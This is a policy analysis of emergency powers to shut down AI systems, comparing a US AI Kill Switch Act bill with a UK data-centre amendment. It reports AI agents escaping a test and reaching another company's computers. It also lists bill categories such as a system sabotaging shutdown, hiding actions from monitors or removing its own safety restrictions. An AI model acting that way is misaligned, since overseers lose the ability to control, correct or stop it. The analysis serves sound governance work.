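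OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the breach the day after it made the connection, and later published far more detail than these laws require. The think tank IAPS warned in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that policymakers relied on such voluntary disclosure to learn of the breach. A less open company might have quietly stopped its models without telling Hugging Face who had attacked it.

### Preparing before an emergency

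Before the breach, several researchers had called for better preparation. In September 2024, a group of AI experts including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan urged governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Earlier that year, Wasil and colleagues studied how the US government would handle three emergencies: a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign actor, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

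Wasil and colleagues recommended a government response unit, regular drills, a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, and plans with "triggers" that specify in advance when to activate a response. A hotline would help the worried employees in their loss-of-control scenario, who do not know whom to contact. It would have made less difference at OpenAI, where the people who saw the warnings did not realise how serious they were. A written trigger might have worked better. If any unauthorised internet access had automatically ended a test, OpenAI might have stopped in May.

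Resident inspectors, another of their recommendations, could also have noticed the warnings if they had had the expertise and access to internal tests. They would be useful mainly for models that only the developer uses, because outsiders otherwise see nothing of those models until something goes wrong.

The Institute for Law & AI made a similar case after the breach. By then, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed failures to contain AI agents. At an event on August 24, Arnold called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident (LawAI, 2026). The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also separates reporting from response, and says no federal plan covers what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

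Germany, where one of the hypothetical servers is located, shows one practical difficulty in building that capability. The AI security institute it decided to establish in June 2026 is likely to test models and advise the government, while other agencies keep the enforcement powers. LawAI suggests limiting what the institute shares with those agencies, because developers may withhold information if it could lead to penalties. That separation makes sense for routine testing, but in an emergency the people who understood the danger would need a quick and lawful way to tell those who could order a shutdown.

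In Britain, regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could probably restrict access to an AI model or direct a data centre, though ministers have been reluctant to use the Act. A think tank report covered by TIME therefore overstated the legal gap when it found that the government lacked the emergency powers to deal with AI-enabled disasters.

### Would existing powers and cooperation be enough?

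Some writers think the main problem is a lack of planning rather than a lack of law. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* argues that governments already have the legal tools and that existing international rules contain the components of an emergency plan. On this view, governments should agree on who declares an emergency, who informs the public and how to stay in contact if normal communications fail.

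Several pieces of evidence support this argument. The June order took two models offline in one evening without a new statute. In July, two companies stopped an AI attack and its source without any order. In the second scenario, each country already has the power to seize its server. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also finds, from case studies of past crises, that governments respond best through existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. New powers could slow the response if officials had to work out which agency was in charge.

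But the June and July cases both involved American companies that wanted to stay in business and eventually stopped their models. Cooperation would be less reliable if a developer believed that its model was safe, or that a competitor would overtake it during a pause. The government would then need a power that could survive a legal challenge, and it is hard to name one for a purely domestic danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

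Planning alone could close some of the gaps. Governments and hosting companies could exchange emergency contacts, agree how to verify an order and practise shutting down a test system in several countries at once, mostly without new legislation. These exercises would also provide measured times to replace some of the estimates in the two tables. But planning cannot supply a missing legal trigger. Even if a drill showed that a developer could withdraw its model in 20 minutes, officials might still have no legal authority to require it.

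## Would the proposed AI shutdown laws close the gaps?

Two proposals from 2026 would let officials order an AI system shut down in an emergency without relying on a law meant for exports, wars or sanctions. A US bill would give the Department of Homeland Security this power over the largest AI companies, and a British amendment would have let a minister shut down data centres. The US bill would close the widest gap in American law, because it requires no foreign link. Neither proposal would deal well with a danger that has not yet caused an incident, or with a copy of an AI system that an unknown person runs on rented servers.

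### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill numbered H.R. 9917, would make large AI companies maintain a working off switch and let Homeland Security order them to use it. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, is a Democratic congressman from California. The text, dated July 13, applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, or a product that contains such a system.
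- It makes the technology available to others, for example through a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill values computing at US cloud prices, so a developer could not avoid the law by using its own cheaper chips. A developer could more easily fall outside the revenue test. A company that released its first model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion by the summer would not meet the test until 2028. The small firm with the customer-service chatbot might use a model that cost more than $100 million to train, but its revenue would keep it outside the law.

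CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, would revise these definitions every year. It would also have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules on the off switch. Companies would need to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. CISA would have to consider requiring milder options too, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

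Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, which is too slow for an emergency. The British cybersecurity bill would require regulated organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### When Homeland Security could order a shutdown

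The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
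3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second category requires harm. Examples of the fourth include a system that removes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. The earlier scenario, in which a Californian company's model starts breaking into hospitals, would probably qualify on the first morning. Homeland Security could act even though the threat was entirely domestic and no hospital had sued. Its order would also have the clear authorization from Congress that three Supreme Court justices demanded in the tariff ruling.

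The fourth category is very broad. If the small firm's chatbot granted refunds that the firm had told it to refuse, a lawyer could argue that the underlying model was pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary could order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a complete shutdown over refunds would be unlawful. But the company would have to comply with the order before challenging it.

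A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then have to check, for example by inspecting the site. This check is one of the bill's better features, because a developer may mistakenly believe it has stopped every copy.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not pause the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, but the company could ask the judges to pause the order while the case is pending. It might do better to skip reconsideration, because the D.C. Circuit often treats an order as not yet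 final for a party that has asked the agency to reconsider it.

Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The higher fine would be almost 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion. Homeland Security would have to hold a hearing before imposing either fine, so the fines would do little to stop a defiant company right away. The department could instead ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

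A company whose off switch failed might escape punishment, because the bill does not count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Lieu presumably meant to forgive small, good-faith faults, but the wording also covers a fault that leaves a dangerous model running.

### Dangers outside the US bill

Homeland Security could not issue an order merely because an incident was likely. The earlier example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, would not be a covered incident. Even if someone used the model to make one, the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbreak that nobody had used in an attack, like the one behind the June order to Anthropic, probably would not qualify. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only where it describes the technical measures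 CISA should consider requiring, not where it grants the power to order a shutdown.

The bill also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so developers can provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without having to report it as an emergency. OpenAI's July breach began in a test but reached another company's computers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left that environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment. The bill covers technology that a company makes available to third parties, and OpenAI could add that it had never offered the model most responsible for the breach to anyone outside the company.

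The bill may not reach a stray copy of a model, because an order must go to the "covered entity at issue", meaning a company that operates the technology and earns money from it. Amazon or Google might qualify for a model that it sells to its own cloud customers, but a host that rents out a server without knowing that a stolen model runs on it would not. The bill would therefore give officials no new power over the host in Virginia in the earlier scenario of a system with no known operator. The developer of an open-weight model could switch off its own hosted version but not the copies that others had downloaded.

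H.R. 9917 is still only a bill and, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Britain's "last-resort powers"

British campaigners took the opposite approach and targeted the data centres where models run. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend Britain's network security rules to data centres. He worked with the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* campaign run by ControlAI, which seeks stricter AI regulation. Eleven MPs from several parties supported the proposal, but Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed it.

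Sobel told MPs on June 2 that Britain had no way to "pull the plug" on a dangerous AI cyberattack. He said the proposed power would also cover superintelligent AI that developers were building in British data centres, and would apply when there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

The clause itself was narrower than his speech. Under Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), known as new clause 12, ministers could write regulations giving the responsible minister, the Secretary of State, power to shut down a data centre or an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

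- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important network.
- An AI system running in a data centre caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

New clause 12 would have let a minister act before a catastrophe, but only after a network had been compromised. The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The power would not have covered a company secretly training a superintelligent model in London, although Sobel had named this threat. The clause mentioned superintelligence only as a subject for the government's six-monthly reports on the causes of AI emergencies.

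The same condition would make the power hard to use against a system with no known operator. An order against such a system could sensibly go to a data centre, which can disconnect a server without knowing who rented it. But a program that someone runs under a stolen identity is not a service that the public uses. Sobel could have fixed this by covering any AI system that a data centre hosts.

MPs never voted on new clause 12. They debated it with many other amendments on June 16, rejected the three they voted on, and then passed the bill without a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

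### The government's reply

Ministers had resisted special rules for AI from early on. In February, when an MP proposed separate reporting for AI incidents, the minister answered that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records the exchange.

Members of the House of Lords returned to the question of whom the bill should cover. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes several amendments from Baroness Kidron. One was meant to find out whether the rules for digital services would apply to AI models and agents. Another would have let the regulator, Ofcom, apply the bill to a small data centre if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by early September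 peers were also calling for a power to switch off dangerous systems, and that they described this power as a "vital safety net".

The Cabinet Office rejected the "kill switch" idea on September 11, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, includes a similar objection from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that switching off access "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems that American companies build.

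This is a good argument against relying on a national off switch to stop superintelligence, but it applies less strongly to the more ordinary emergency in new clause 12. If a system in a London data centre were attacking the electricity grid, shutting it down would help even if the same model remained available in California.

The government did move towards more oversight. In September it declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI but said it was "exploring" narrower action (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action*). On October 19 it proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says consultation with industry and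 detailed regulations would follow.

Elle Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. This power could help with detection, which has often been the slowest stage, but an inspector who found a dangerous model would still need another power to stop it.

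Even without new clause 12, the bill may already let a minister order a large data centre to disconnect a dangerous AI system, through its separate power to direct regulated companies for national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra also proposed "vendor-related directions" on the government's behalf, for particular circumstances involving a risk to national security. These would probably concern a supplier's products, much as directions in 2022 restricted Huawei equipment in British telecom networks. Such a direction might require an electricity company to stop using a certain AI service, which would protect the company but leave the service running for everyone else.

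The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on December 7, according to Business Quarter. The bill's final terms were therefore still open. Also on December 7, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a broader British AI law, telling the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

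The table compares the US bill and new clause 12 in the situations that existing law handles badly.

| Danger | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK new clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A large US company's hosted model attacks hospitals | Covered | Covered only if the model runs in a UK data centre |
| A system with no known operator runs on rented servers | Not covered | Doubtful, unless many people or essential services use it |
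| Tests reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has used | Not covered | Not covered |
| A model that only its developer uses escapes during a test | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Many people run copies of an open-weight model | Covers only large commercial operators | Covers only widely used copies in UK data centres |

### Free speech and a fair hearing

In the United States, a developer could argue that a shutdown order violates the First Amendment. Courts are very suspicious of *prior restraints*, orders that forbid expression before anyone has proved it unlawful. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had closed a newspaper. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would endanger national security.

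Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Users could separately claim that a shutdown violates their First Amendment right to receive information. Their case would be weaker than that of WeChat's users in 2020, because they can often switch to a competitor's model.

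The government's reason for acting would matter more. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, since the prostitution had nothing to do with selling books. An order to stop AI agents from hacking into hospitals would resemble that case. If Homeland Security shut down a chatbot because it had begun to praise an opposition candidate, the order would look much more like the one in *Near*. The bill's definition of loss of control could cover both the hacking and the praise, since the developer might have intended neither.

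Companies also have a right to due process, which normally means notice and a hearing before the government takes away their property. Courts make an exception for emergencies if a hearing follows soon afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous coal mines immediately. The law required the government to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and a closure order expired after 30 days unless there had been a public hearing.

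The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit but lets the Secretary refuse by not responding. It guarantees no hearing on the order itself and sets no expiry date. A court could well uphold a sudden shutdown on these terms but still object if the shutdown continued for weeks while the company waited for an explanation.

### Political misuse and false alarms

A government could also use a shutdown power against a developer it dislikes. In February 2026, for example, the Defense Secretary threatened to use emergency law against Anthropic, though not over a safety failure. Under Lieu's bill, a member of the President's cabinet would decide whether an incident had occurred, and the officials whom that member must consult also serve the President.

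Supporters can answer that the bill limits the Secretary to listed incidents, requires a report to Congress and guarantees access to a court. The June order to Anthropic came with none of these protections. Officials who lack a suitable power may use an unsuitable one, as they arguably did in June. This is a strong reason to write a proper procedure, but the bill would not make that procedure exclusive, so an official who could not prove a covered incident could still try an export control letter.

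Honest mistakes may be more common than abuse. Suppose a monitoring system catches 99% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless episodes. If one in every 1,000 unusual episodes is a real incident, then out of 100,000 episodes the system will catch 99 of the 100 real incidents and wrongly flag 999 harmless episodes. Only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

These figures are invented, but rare dangers always create this problem. The US bill makes it worse by setting no standard of proof. The Secretary only has to "determine" that an incident has occurred, whereas new clause 12 required reasonable grounds. Supporters can reply that officials can lift a mistaken order within days, while nobody can reverse a disaster. That is a good argument for briefly suspending a model with many substitutes, but it is less persuasive if the model helps run an ambulance service.

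### The people who depend on the model

A shutdown could harm users who had nothing to do with the incident. For example, a hospital might summarise patients' records with another company's software without knowing which developer's model the software uses. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, argues that authorities need a map of such connections before they act. Without one, they may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services far beyond the incident.

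The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this risk. CISA would have to consider possible damage to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. But the bill measures an emergency order against the seriousness of the incident, and does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause. A hospital would receive notice where practicable, but only the AI company could appeal under the bill.

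Foreign users would be in the same position. After the June order, researchers at the University of Surrey urged Britain to treat the loss of access to frontier AI as a national risk and to negotiate guarantees with other governments. They also recommended running advanced models locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch". A British hospital with a local backup could tolerate an American shutdown far better than one with only a contract.

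New clause 12 could have caused wider damage because it would have let the minister shut down an entire data centre, including every other customer's service. The minister could have targeted the AI system alone, but only if the data centre's staff could identify and isolate it.

### Which safeguards would help most?

Both proposals include useful protections, and each lacks some that the other has. Older emergency laws supply examples of what is missing.

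| Safeguard | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK new clause 12 | Example from existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated orders | From suspending one account to a full shutdown | One AI system or a whole data centre | Australian directions must be proportionate and technically feasible |
| Drills | None required | Regular exercises and a secure communication channel | None among the powers compared earlier |
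| Prompt review | Five days, by the Secretary who gave the order | None specified for a shutdown direction | An Indian committee considers emergency website blocks within 48 hours |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, with no deadline | High Court, if officials use enforcement powers | A US restraining order without notice requires an early hearing |
| Compensation | None | High Court may order it in the same cases | A private applicant for a US restraining order provides security |
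| Expiry | None | None | British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days |
| Report to lawmakers | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate if possible | Parliament must approve British emergency regulations within seven days |

Graduated orders would do the most to protect dependent users, provided developers build the controls in advance. Suppose a model is attacking computers by writing and running programs. A developer that can disable only this ability could stop the attack while hospitals kept using the model for summaries. If the model kept getting around the restriction, Homeland Security could order a full shutdown. Starting with the mildest measure would waste time in a fast attack, so the law should let officials skip steps when they can explain why.

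Drills are the cheapest improvement. They would show whether an order reached the right person, whether the off switch worked and which customers lost service. They would also give engineers a reason to find hidden dependencies before an emergency. New clause 12 was better on this point than H.R. 9917, which would require companies to maintain an off switch but not expressly to test it.

Having to compensate companies for mistaken orders may make officials check their evidence more carefully, but it may also make them hesitate when they should act. New clause 12 left the decision on compensation to the High Court. It also tied court relief and compensation to the government's enforcement powers, so a data centre that obeyed a direction immediately might have had a weaker claim than one that resisted. A better rule would compensate companies that complied with a mistaken order and let seriously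 affected customers claim too.

The lack of an expiry date is the easiest fault to correct. Congress could, for example, let Homeland Security order a shutdown alone for up to 72 hours, then require a judge's approval to extend it. The government could still act quickly, but it would have to show the judge its evidence first if it wanted more time.
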